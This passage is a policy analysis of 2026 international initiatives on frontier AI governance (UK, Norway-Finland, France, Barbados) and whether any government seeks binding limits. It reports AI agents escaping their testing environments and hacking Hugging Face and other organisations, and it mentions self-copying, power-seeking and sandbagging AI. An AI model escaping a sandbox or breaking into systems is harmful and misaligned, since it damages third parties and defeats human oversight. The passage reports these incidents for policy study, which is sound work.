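As written, none of them is strictly a limit. Human control comes closest. Burnham spoke of drawing "a line in the sand" and wants human control at every level of AI development. Taken literally, that would forbid companies from letting AI build its successor unsupervised. But a working rule would have to define control. Suppose AI does 95 per cent of the work on a company's next model, and an engineer approves each stage without being able to check most of it. The company could claim that the engineer was in control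 because they could always refuse. A critic could reply that approving work without understanding it is not control. Burnham's wording does not settle who would be right, who would decide, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

The guardrail of keeping AI from bad actors could also become a limit. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computing power can run the model, including criminals. A government that took this guardrail seriously might forbid companies to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, though Burnham has not proposed that.

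Some of the vagueness may come from haste. A person familiar with the preparations told Politico that Burnham and his team were still working on the principles the weekend before the Monday hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal more work. Burnham's allies reject the suggestion that he merely wanted a headline, and he has repeated the main themes since September.

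One of the companies, Anthropic, went further than the prime minister that day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer. In an essay that month, he had also included measures to manage the pace of frontier AI development among his principles for legislation. The delay is short, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, but it does hold back development, as a limit would.

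### What Britain has bound itself to at home

Prime Minister Burnham has created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This could matter because Britain has no technology ministry, so AI might otherwise be no department's clear responsibility. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in an earlier spending review. Neither the committee nor the funding restricts AI developers.

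The main legislation in the Downing Street announcement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. So far, the law Britain has promised after an AI-enabled attack covers the possible targets of such attacks, not the companies that develop frontier models. Campaigners who use small incidents to win support for limits risk the same result.

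Burnham has asked frontier developers for transparency and offered them the institute's help. The announcement does not mention the bill from the 2024 manifesto. Britain could do more alone than most countries, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British rule against training or releasing certain systems would affect at least one leading developer, even if its American parent could move the work elsewhere. It would also give other governments a definition of those systems to copy. Without such a rule, Burnham is asking other countries to accept principles that Britain has not yet made binding on companies at home.

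### The G20 as a forum

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it meets in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no charter and no voting rule, and its leaders normally issue a declaration only when all of them agree. Their declarations are not legally binding.

Canada went ahead on landmines without the great powers, but Burnham has chosen a forum that includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Either country can therefore hold out for a text that places no obligations on its own companies. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry internationally when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. If that is right, both countries will resist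 the guardrail on independent checks.

The G20 has also just taken the opposite approach. On 2 September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina, its ministers adopted the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the United States had proposed. The principles call on governments to apply existing rules where they can, regulate only where there are gaps, and consider what is lost by delaying a technology. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that all members backed them, including China and Russia. The published principles contain no clause against creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although Eastland reports that they do, and the United States did intend to press for one, according to Stan (2026) in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

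Britain endorsed a call for G20 members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" less than three weeks before Burnham asked for a single set of global standards. In their statement from the same meeting, G20 ministers also affirmed that consumers would determine through free competition which AI models best met their needs. The G20 position and Burnham's do not flatly contradict each other, because the principles allow new rules for problems that existing law cannot handle, and AI that improves itself without supervision is a plausible example. But any government that dislikes the compact can quote the agreed principles against it.

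*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI governance as a race or a rivalry. Turobov takes this as evidence that the members have built up real cooperation. It may only show that governments avoid the language of rivalry in documents that don't bind them, since the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 were non-binding too. A compact on AI has also been proposed before. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed one at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, with human oversight and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, according to *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025).

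The 2008 precedent is stronger, but it depended on an existing crisis, in which banks were failing and every participating government was losing money. Chatham House expects that lasting rules on AI may also come only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is plainly worse than coordinating.

Unanimity in the G20 is a custom, and hosts have gone ahead without it. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other leaders adopted a declaration over its objections. In September 2026 the United States, as host, issued a statement on trade imbalances that every member except China supported, as iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla* reports. Burnham could do the same with a stricter compact in Manchester, but it would then lack the support of the United States, China or both, and he would lose the main advantage of using the G20. One person close to the government's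 discussions nevertheless told Politico that Britain needed something like a coalition of the willing.

Others in government favour two stages. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards, many already in development, that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. The standards could reach companies quickly, but each company would judge its own compliance, and any limit would have to wait for the formal agreement.

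As of 4 December 2026, G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami later in the month, where Trump is to hand the G20 presidency to Burnham and the leaders are to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles. The institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the meeting, but British officials do not expect a separate session on AI and plan to promote the four guardrails in private conversations. The war in Ukraine will probably dominate the meeting, because Trump has invited Russia. A Labour MP told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

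Burnham told the Liaison Committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on guardrails. Jonathan Black, who negotiated for British prime ministers at the G20, expects the preparatory meetings this winter and in March to settle what the leaders will try to agree on. If Britain wants the compact to contain a limit, it has until about March to propose one.

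## Norway and Finland, France, and Barbados: the AI initiatives of autumn 2026

While Britain prepared for a G20 summit in November 2027, other governments launched three initiatives on frontier AI in about ten weeks. Norway and Finland published a call for control of the most advanced models on 21 September 2026. France won support from governments and companies for a second text on 9 November, and Barbados and the UN held a summit in Bridgetown later that month. The initiatives followed a summer in which AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations, and public warnings in September from people who build such systems about where the work was heading.

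### Break-ins and insider warnings

An AI agent carries out many-step tasks with little supervision, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer network. In July OpenAI said its agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

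These incidents made the issue easier to campaign on by making it clearer who was to blame. When a criminal uses a model to attack somebody, the developer can blame the criminal. In the Hugging Face incident, the developer was running the agents itself, so campaigners could name the culprit and the victim and draw a direct link between them. But the victim was a company and the damage was to its computers, so there was no injury to photograph, and the catastrophe that worries people most had not happened.

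On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal for slower development. Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had also called for slower development.

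People tend to believe a warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests, and a company that sells AI models stands to lose money if development slows. But the company may also benefit, since a warning advertises how powerful its product is, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors more than large ones. The break-ins are better evidence in this respect, because they happened regardless of the companies' motives for talking about them. Norwegian AI researchers disagreed about both the risks and the pace of development, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

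### Støre telephones his colleagues

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had backed the ban on cluster munitions as foreign minister. In an interview published on 16 September, he said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of what they produced, the authorities would have stepped in. He found it striking that the leaders of America's three largest AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms. He said he was already in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response and expected to discuss it at the UN General Assembly the following week. Five days after the interview was published, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their call with twenty other leaders.

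The comparison with arms makers explains well why a government should care, but it is less useful as a guide to what Norway can do. A government can close an out-of-control weapons factory on its own territory, but the companies Støre meant are American. Norway could restrict the sale of their products to Norwegians, which would hardly affect how they develop their next model.

His digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less conceded this on the day of the launch. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) report in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* that when an interviewer asked him what a call would change, he said it was a fair question. He answered that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research.

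Norway reached this decision much faster than its decision to act on cluster munitions. That one took years of work by parliament and NGOs, a party's election promise and the army's embarrassing test results. In 2026 the prime minister read what industry insiders were saying and picked up the phone. By the time Norway announced negotiations on cluster munitions, its officials had learned a good deal about which rules would fail and why, but they had much less time to learn this about frontier AI.

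### The three demands

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the English version of the leaders' text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, first grants that AI could improve lives, science and economies. It then lists recent incidents in which capable systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission. It cites scientists and executives who fear that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The leaders say that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control and must comply with international law, and they then make three demands.

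The first is that companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to a model to assess its risks.

The leaders ask companies for a "mandatory" test, but a company can abandon a test it imposes on itself, so somebody with legal authority over the company would have to require it. The leaders do not say who that should be. They also do not say what should happen to a model that fails, so the request as written describes a duty to test rather than a limit on frontier AI.

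This demand also does not fit the incident that helped to prompt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a testing environment while they were still being tested. More testing before deployment would not have stopped that attack, and might create more opportunities for similar ones. A rule to prevent such attacks would have to cover development itself, for example by forbidding companies to test an agent's hacking skills on any machine with a route to the internet.

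The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Incident reporting fits the summer's events better, since the public learned of the break-ins largely from what companies chose to announce. The promise of access gives poorer countries a reason to sign, because few could evaluate a frontier model on their own.

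The third demand, which goes furthest, is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that governments have agreed to treat as dangerous, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. Governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

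If states agreed on a threshold and a company's new model passed it, the English text would require them to meet. They might then decide to halt the model's release, or they might only issue a statement. A Norwegian news agency's summary of the call, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reproduce, makes this demand sound much stronger, with the institution summoning states that cross the limits it has set. But no state has accepted such a limit, so the summary describes what the institution might become after a further agreement.

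Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Stubb told Politico that he personally preferred something like the IAEA within the UN system, according to the Greek news site Infocom. He left the form open so that doubts about the UN would not lead governments to reject the idea. Most IAEA inspectors check whether governments are keeping their promise not to turn nuclear material into weapons. Inspectors of frontier AI would need a comparable promise to check, and the September call does not contain one.

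### A slower pace, left out of the text

The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, as Infocom reports. They had certainly considered the idea. In the Norwegian press release, Stubb says that humanity can compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thinks cooperation is the best way forward. (In the Finnish version, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the third option is to withdraw.)

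Støre came closer to endorsing a limit when he said in the same announcements that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that allows people to keep control of it. A binding rule to that effect would require a company to slow down whenever its safety methods fell behind its models. The 22 leaders did not ask for such a rule, so they asked for less than Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for that month. The three executives had promised little, however, since each could wait for the others to slow down first.

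The most likely reason for the omission is that Stubb wanted to build momentum until the United States and China joined. He argued that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. He also said that he and Støre did not take a doom-laden view of AI, and named three worries: biological weapons made with the help of AI, cyber-attacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems that kill. A government could act on all three without slowing AI development in general.

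The strategy reverses the one that worked for landmines and cluster munitions, when Canada and Norway started with a strict rule and accepted that the great powers would stay outside. Støre and Stubb started with mild demands in the hope that the great powers would join. That makes sense for frontier AI, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. But the signatories gave up a demand for slower development before either country had offered anything in return, and neither had joined by late October.

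### Who signed, and who did not

Press counts of the signatories differ because reporters counted different things. Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland had two signatories, its president and its prime minister. The Straits Times reached 21 by counting the European Union alongside the countries, and Infocom wrongly reported 22 countries.

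More governments joined over the next month. Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, 'Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü' toplantısına katıldı* (2026), citing Turkish foreign ministry sources, says 30 countries and the Commission supported the call by 22 October. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* says nine countries followed an original 21. That total of 30 probably either excludes the Commission or counts it as a country.

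The first signatories were Canada and countries from Europe, Africa, the Gulf, Central Asia and the Asia-Pacific region, including Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Five of them (Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and South Africa) had belonged to the ten-member core group on landmines. The first list included no Latin American country, and it lacked both Austria and Mexico, which had helped lead all three weapons bans.

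The September call has thirty supporters, close to the number that Petrova found behind the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns when each took off. The similarity is less encouraging than it looks, because the governments in those campaigns wanted a ban, or at least a new legal instrument, while those behind the September call have agreed to explore an institution.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland were absent from the launch. Senior American and Chinese officials had met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, and their presidents were due to meet on the 24th. Any limit those two countries agreed on would matter more than one agreed on by the 20 governments that signed, which were not part of those talks.

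António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call on the day of its launch, as an earlier secretary-general had welcomed Canada's invitation on landmines. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that he also welcomed a brief on the loss of human control, published that day by the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The panel said that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that a few days earlier Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The organisers therefore had his support, but he cannot commit the UN's members to anything.

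### The meeting of 28 October

Støre and Stubb invited supporters to an online meeting five weeks later, and leaders from 31 countries took part. Afterwards Støre said they agreed that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. According to the Norwegian government's account, relayed by the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, experts from interested countries will study how to make the use of AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. The published accounts give no deadline for this work.

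The participants' proposals were practical and voluntary. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot programme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He wanted governments, businesses and other organisations that use frontier models to share what went wrong, even when nobody was harmed.

This reporting pilot is probably the most useful idea to come out of the meeting, because it could start without the United States or China. A hospital in Singapore or a bank in Norway can report that an agent ignored its instructions, whoever built the model. But the pilot would miss what happens inside the developers' laboratories, where the summer's break-ins began.

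Hakan Fidan, the Turkish foreign minister, proposed opening the international network of AI safety institutes to every willing country and writing voluntary guidelines for critical areas. He also wanted countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations. If Canada's institute had evaluated a model, for example, Kenya could rely on the result instead of repeating the work. Developers would have fewer tests to pass, but they would also be tempted to choose the most lenient evaluator unless countries first agreed on what an evaluation must include.

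Romania offered to share its expertise in thematic groups. Its foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, spoke about cyber threats, disinformation and military uses of AI, which mostly concern how people use the technology. A broad agenda makes it easier to recruit governments with different worries, but each new subject leaves less time to discuss what developers may build.

Norway plans to follow up the September call in 2027, when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Micaelsen announced this in Copenhagen on 6 November and said the safety of the most advanced models would be the chair's main priority. Six of the eight countries in the region signed the call at its launch, so this forum will mainly help Norway coordinate with governments that already agree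 with it. Norway's joint statement with Britain, which the Cabinet Office published, could reach further. Støre had already asked the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20, which he sees as more focused forums than the UN, to do more.

Finland has also worked through the European Union. Before EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI, it and Estonia sent a letter asking for EU measures against serious AI incidents and an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. In the same letter, the two governments asked for investment in European frontier models as an economic priority, arguing that Europe could still compete at the frontier. A government that wants both safety and its own developers will find a cap on development harder to accept if the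 cap would stop European companies from catching up.

Hungary asked for a network of national contacts whom a company could alert if it lost control of a model, and for a team of evaluators with security clearance. On 1 December its technology minister went further, saying the EU should take a common position and initiate an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. France's digital minister also wanted Europe to help shape AI safety frameworks, while Estonia's minister stressed the need for a global understanding of emerging risks. Germany's minister was mainly concerned that Europe needed to catch up in developing advanced models.

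### The Paris call

Emmanuel Macron had not signed the Norwegian-Finnish text. On 9 November he held his own online meeting, and the French presidency announced a common text that both governments and companies had signed. The seven companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, according to Libnanews (2026).

The developers pledged to disclose the known risks of their models and to build in ways to interrupt them. Evaluators are to consider malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results will go into a public directory. The signatories also backed better incident reporting and clearer responsibilities. The French announcement included no timetable for these commitments and no penalties for companies that fail to meet them.

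The promise about interruption comes closest to a limit. A company that kept it could switch a model off in an emergency, which would be useful. But the promise, as reported, covers only the means of stopping a model and does not require a company to use them in any particular circumstances.

Because the companies sign the commitments themselves, they have a large say in the content and are unlikely to sign anything that would hurt them. The advantage is that the promises come from the organisations that would have to carry them out. At Dublin in 2008, by contrast, no government could say that the manufacturers of cluster munitions had agreed to the text. Britain's experience there also suggests that a public commitment can later be used against whoever made it. If a company that signed in Paris released a model it could not interrupt, critics could quote its commitment.

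The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined the meeting, along with the prime ministers of Britain, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Bahrain and Sierra Leone sent representatives, and Altman and Amodei attended online. Taking part did not mean endorsing the text, and Bessent's presence did not commit the United States to anything. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that the participants had not agreed on a common rule.

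Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by the time of the Bridgetown summit, according to the financial news site FinanzNachrichten. He added that companies should have to agree to the call's principles before gaining access to a market.

If a large market such as the EU refused products from companies that had not signed, the text would gain some of the force it lacks, because few developers would want to lose those customers. But a company that had signed could still sell any system, whatever its capabilities, unless the principles themselves became stricter. The idea would also need legislation, and France cannot close the European market by itself.

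### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados is too small to count as a middle power by most definitions, and it has little influence on AI companies. Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. "Put simply, we need a common foundation for AI safety," he said, adding that the purpose was not to stop innovation or spread fear.

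Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, emphasized power more than Støre or Macron had. Guterres said AI was driving the biggest transfer of power in human history, from governments to a few companies and people. He thought the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were not equipped to deal with it. Mottley said the horse had already bolted, and only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

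Framing the issue as the concentration of power may overcome one of its weaknesses, the lack of particular victims, because this framing has easily recognised losers. They include small countries that depend on a few foreign companies and have no say in what those companies do. The framing also appeals to the principle that states are equal. African governments similarly wanted to show their independence when they refused the American requests on landmines.

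Limits on development may not be the remedy for unequal power, since governments that feel left out may want more access to AI, sooner. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", and said in the same speech that it needed to spread more quickly, especially in the global South. Many delegates from poorer countries could agree with both statements. The September call has the same tension, since its signatories want stronger oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

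Before a call for discussions on a framework could lead to a rule, governments would also have to agree to hold the discussions, choose a forum, and decide what the framework should cover and whether it should be binding. The General Assembly could begin the process by majority vote, as it did with the nuclear ban, so neither the United States nor China could stop it from starting. But Guterres, the summit's most prominent advocate, leaves office at the end of December 2026. He will have had only weeks to turn his proposal into a mandate, and his successor may have other priorities.

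### The three initiatives compared

| | September call | Paris call | Bridgetown summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Testing and independent evaluation; shared incident reports; exploring an international institution | Disclosure of risks; means of interrupting models; evaluations with a public directory | Discussions on a multilateral risk management framework |
| Forum | Launched beside the UN General Assembly; online meeting and expert talks | Online meeting called by France | Summit hosted by Barbados and the UN |
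| Participants | 30 countries and the European Commission by 22 October | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | UN members are to hold the discussions; France and Microsoft were among those who spoke |
| Deadline | None | None | None |
| Binding force | None | Voluntary commitments, with no penalties | None |
| Role of campaigners | None reported; warnings from company staff helped to prompt it | None reported; companies signed | None reported |

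Accounts of the three initiatives hardly mention NGOs, though campaigners may have done more than this suggests, because short news reports often leave them out. The contrast with the landmine negotiations is still large. In Oslo in 1997, several governments included an NGO representative in their delegations, while in Paris the heads of the companies whose models the text covered took part in the meeting. Company employees did the most to raise the alarm in September, and they know more about frontier models than any outside group. But many of them depend for their living on the companies they are criticising, which may make them harder to organise for the years a treaty takes.

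Without an independent campaign, a government can sign a weak text and receive only praise. During the cluster munitions talks, campaigners publicly accused nine governments of trying to weaken the draft. An independent campaign in autumn 2026 might have similarly challenged the signatories for leaving out the slower pace that industry leaders themselves wanted.

The number of initiatives is partly a sign of enthusiasm. Petrova argues that governments like to be seen leading, and three of them launched their own text when they could have joined another. That competition helps a campaign if every new leader recruits for the same rule. Here, governments put their effort into separate texts with overlapping demands and no agreed way to combine them. Finland supports both the September call and the Paris call, and could support whatever follows from Bridgetown or Burnham's Manchester Compact,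 without ever having to accept a limit.

### A changed issue or a political opening

The attribute explanation helps account for the timing. Until the summer of 2026, campaigners mostly had to describe what AI agents might do, but after the Hugging Face attack they could cite real incidents. The leaders who signed the September call put these incidents before the warnings in their text, and several of their demands, especially shared reporting, fit the incidents closely. Finland, Estonia and Hungary asked the EU for plans to deal with the same kind of event.

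Støre's own explanation points the other way. He said that warnings from company leaders had prompted him to call his colleagues, and he told a Norwegian newspaper much the same at the launch. The Hugging Face attack had been public since July, but he did not make the calls until September. A divided industry is a classic political opening because a government that wants rules no longer faces companies united in calling them unnecessary. Observers could also see the division before any government had responded, so they did not have to infer the opening from its result.

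The two-month delay is weaker evidence than it seems. World leaders gather in New York every September, and a prime minister who had decided in July might well have waited for that meeting. Politicians also choose which reasons to give, and telling voters that even the companies are worried is easier than explaining how an agent got out of a testing environment.

Rishi Sunak held the Bletchley summit in 2023 after similar warnings from company heads, without any attack like the one on Hugging Face. Such warnings were apparently enough to make a government convene others. In 2026, after both warnings and break-ins, governments asked for more: mandatory testing and an international institution. The break-ins may explain the stronger demands, but AI systems had also become far more capable since 2023, which could have been reason enough.

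The two changes were probably not independent. An executive whose company's agents have just hacked a stranger's computers has a new reason to call for caution, and employees have a new reason to speak out. If the break-ins led to the warnings, the issue changed first and created the political opening. If the employees and executives would have spoken anyway because of what they saw in the next generation of models, Støre might have acted without any break-in. Another serious incident at a time when the companies were united against regulation would be a clearer test. If governments responded quickly then, it would be hard to credit their response to divisions in the industry.

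## Whether any government champions limits on frontier AI, and what would lead one to

Concern about AI is now common among governments. At the 2026 UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But a leader can worry about AI, and even host a summit on it, without wanting to limit what companies build. Campaigners have defined such limits much more precisely, so their demands are useful for judging whether a government supports limits.

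### What campaigners ask for

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. As of early December 2026, no government had proposed a text that would meet the deadline.

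The organisers did not say what the red lines should be, which probably helped them recruit senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as leading Chinese scientists. Many of the same people had signed an earlier, more specific statement calling for a ban on AI that copies itself without permission, seeks power, carries out cyber-attacks on its own, or hides its abilities during a test ("sandbagging"). The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have crossed the line on cyber-attacks.

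ControlAI, a London campaign group, wants a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It organised the appeal that more than 100 British parliamentarians backed in 2025, but that appeal was only for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The group's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would also forbid AI that can break out of the environment it runs in and AI that rapidly improves other AI.

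Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation that anyone may use to train a model and stop research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would check compliance largely by tracking advanced chips.

A regulator would apply these limits on frontier AI at different times. A red line on behaviour is easy to explain, but the regulator may learn that a system crosses it only after a company has built the system. A cap on computation applies before training starts, but it is cruder because researchers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap. A ban on superintelligence needs a measurable proxy such as computation, since nobody can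 test a system that doesn't exist yet.

A government that wanted to sponsor a limit today could take the institute's draft and cross out what it disliked, whereas Austria had to write its own draft of the landmine ban in 1996.

### The five-part test

The table applies the test for a champion to each candidate, with "the rule" meaning a limit on frontier AI.

| Part of the test | Britain | Norway and Finland | France | Barbados |
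|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the rule | No: four guardrails, none strictly a limit | No: testing, and thresholds left for later | No, though its text mentions shutdowns during training | No: a framework for managing risks |
| Convenes a process with a date | Yes: G20 summit, November 2027 | No: expert talks without a deadline | No: one meeting, no date for another | No: one summit, no date for talks |
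| Core group and resources | Partly: money and staff, but no group | Partly: many recruits and leaders' time, but no steering group | Partly: governments and companies, but no steering group | Partly: the UN as co-host |
| Accepts the rule at home | No | No | No | No |
| Persists when powerful states object | Doubtful | Partly, with a mild text | Untested | Untested |

No government champions limits on frontier AI, because none has named a specific rule. A government has to name a rule before it can accept or defend it, so the other parts of the test count for little until it has done that.

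France has come closest in its wording. The Paris call, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Signatories also commit to follow the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, at every stage of a model's life. If an authority adopted a standard that forbade training beyond some level of ability until the developer had shown it could control the result, companies that had signed would already have promised to follow it. No authority has yet adopted such a standard.

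Nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on the day, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French campaign group CeSIA, which helped organise the red lines call, thinks the text is too weak.

Britain passes the second part only for a compact that so far contains no limit. On the fourth part, LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that developers who don't give Britain full sight of their new models face the threat of legislation. Such a law would require disclosure. On the fifth part, Burnham contradicted President Trump in a speech but did not join the Norwegian-Finnish call, partly to avoid annoying the White House.

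Norway and Finland have been the most successful at recruiting support. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, 32 states and the European Commission supported their call, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The two countries kept going even after Trump told the UN, a day after the launch, that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". But they had already left out a demand for slower development, which he would have disliked most.

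Barbados is the furthest from championing limits on frontier AI. Gill said that the framework discussed in Bridgetown is neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that the hosts planned no negotiated outcome. According to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*, Prime Minister Mia Mottley called for immediate investment in local infrastructure, data and training so that countries can develop AI for themselves, an aim in some tension with a cap.

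If the rule were only a duty to test models and report incidents, Norway and Finland would meet the first criterion for a champion and could meet the second by setting a deadline for their experts. They may turn out to champion this milder rule.

### Has anyone asked for a pause, cap or ban?

No government appears to have asked for a pause, cap or ban on frontier AI by early December 2026. Among the leaders, Støre came closest when he said that development must go at a pace people can control, but he did not make this a demand.

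The Holy See looks like a natural candidate to champion limits, since it has diplomats all over the world and no AI industry to protect. It ratified the nuclear ban treaty on the day it opened for signature. In 2023 Pope Francis called for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, his successor, Leo XIV, used his first encyclical to warn that AI must not erode human dignity, above all in war. The treaty Francis wanted might limit frontier AI, but neither pope seems to have named a kind of frontier system that companies should not build.

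The American government has held back frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the department lifted the order, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. The order was an export control, unrelated to any international rule, but it shows that a government with authority over a developer can take a model off the market. No other Western government has that authority over Anthropic or OpenAI.

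### Motives for taking the role

Canada and Norway took up their causes partly because particular ministers cared about them. Several politicians now care about AI in the same way. Støre, who was Norway's foreign minister during the cluster munitions talks, has more power now as prime minister. According to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, Burnham has made AI the centre of his G20 presidency and was struck by how fast it had grown as a political issue since he took office in July. But a cause that relies on individual politicians can lose support when they leave office. Macron's last term ends in May 2027, and Guterres is about to leave the UN.

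Domestic campaigners give governments less reason to act than they did on landmines. Burnham faces some pressure from his own party, since Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, said that Britain should have joined its "natural allies" in the Norwegian-Finnish call. CeSIA tries to influence the French government, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that civil society representatives and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio attended the Paris meeting. But there is little sign in Norway of anything like the landmine campaign that Norwegian People's Aid ran inside the Labour Party's county branches.

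Campaigners also disagree about what to ask for. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the September call. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that society was losing control of the companies and not of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now and threaten executives with prison. Enforcement may be quicker, but existing laws mostly punish harm or intrusion after the event, and none of those he mentions would stop a company from training a more capable model. In 1996 landmine campaigners asked ministers for a total ban, whereas AI campaigners now variously ask for red lines, a ban on superintelligence, a cap on computation and prison for chief executives.

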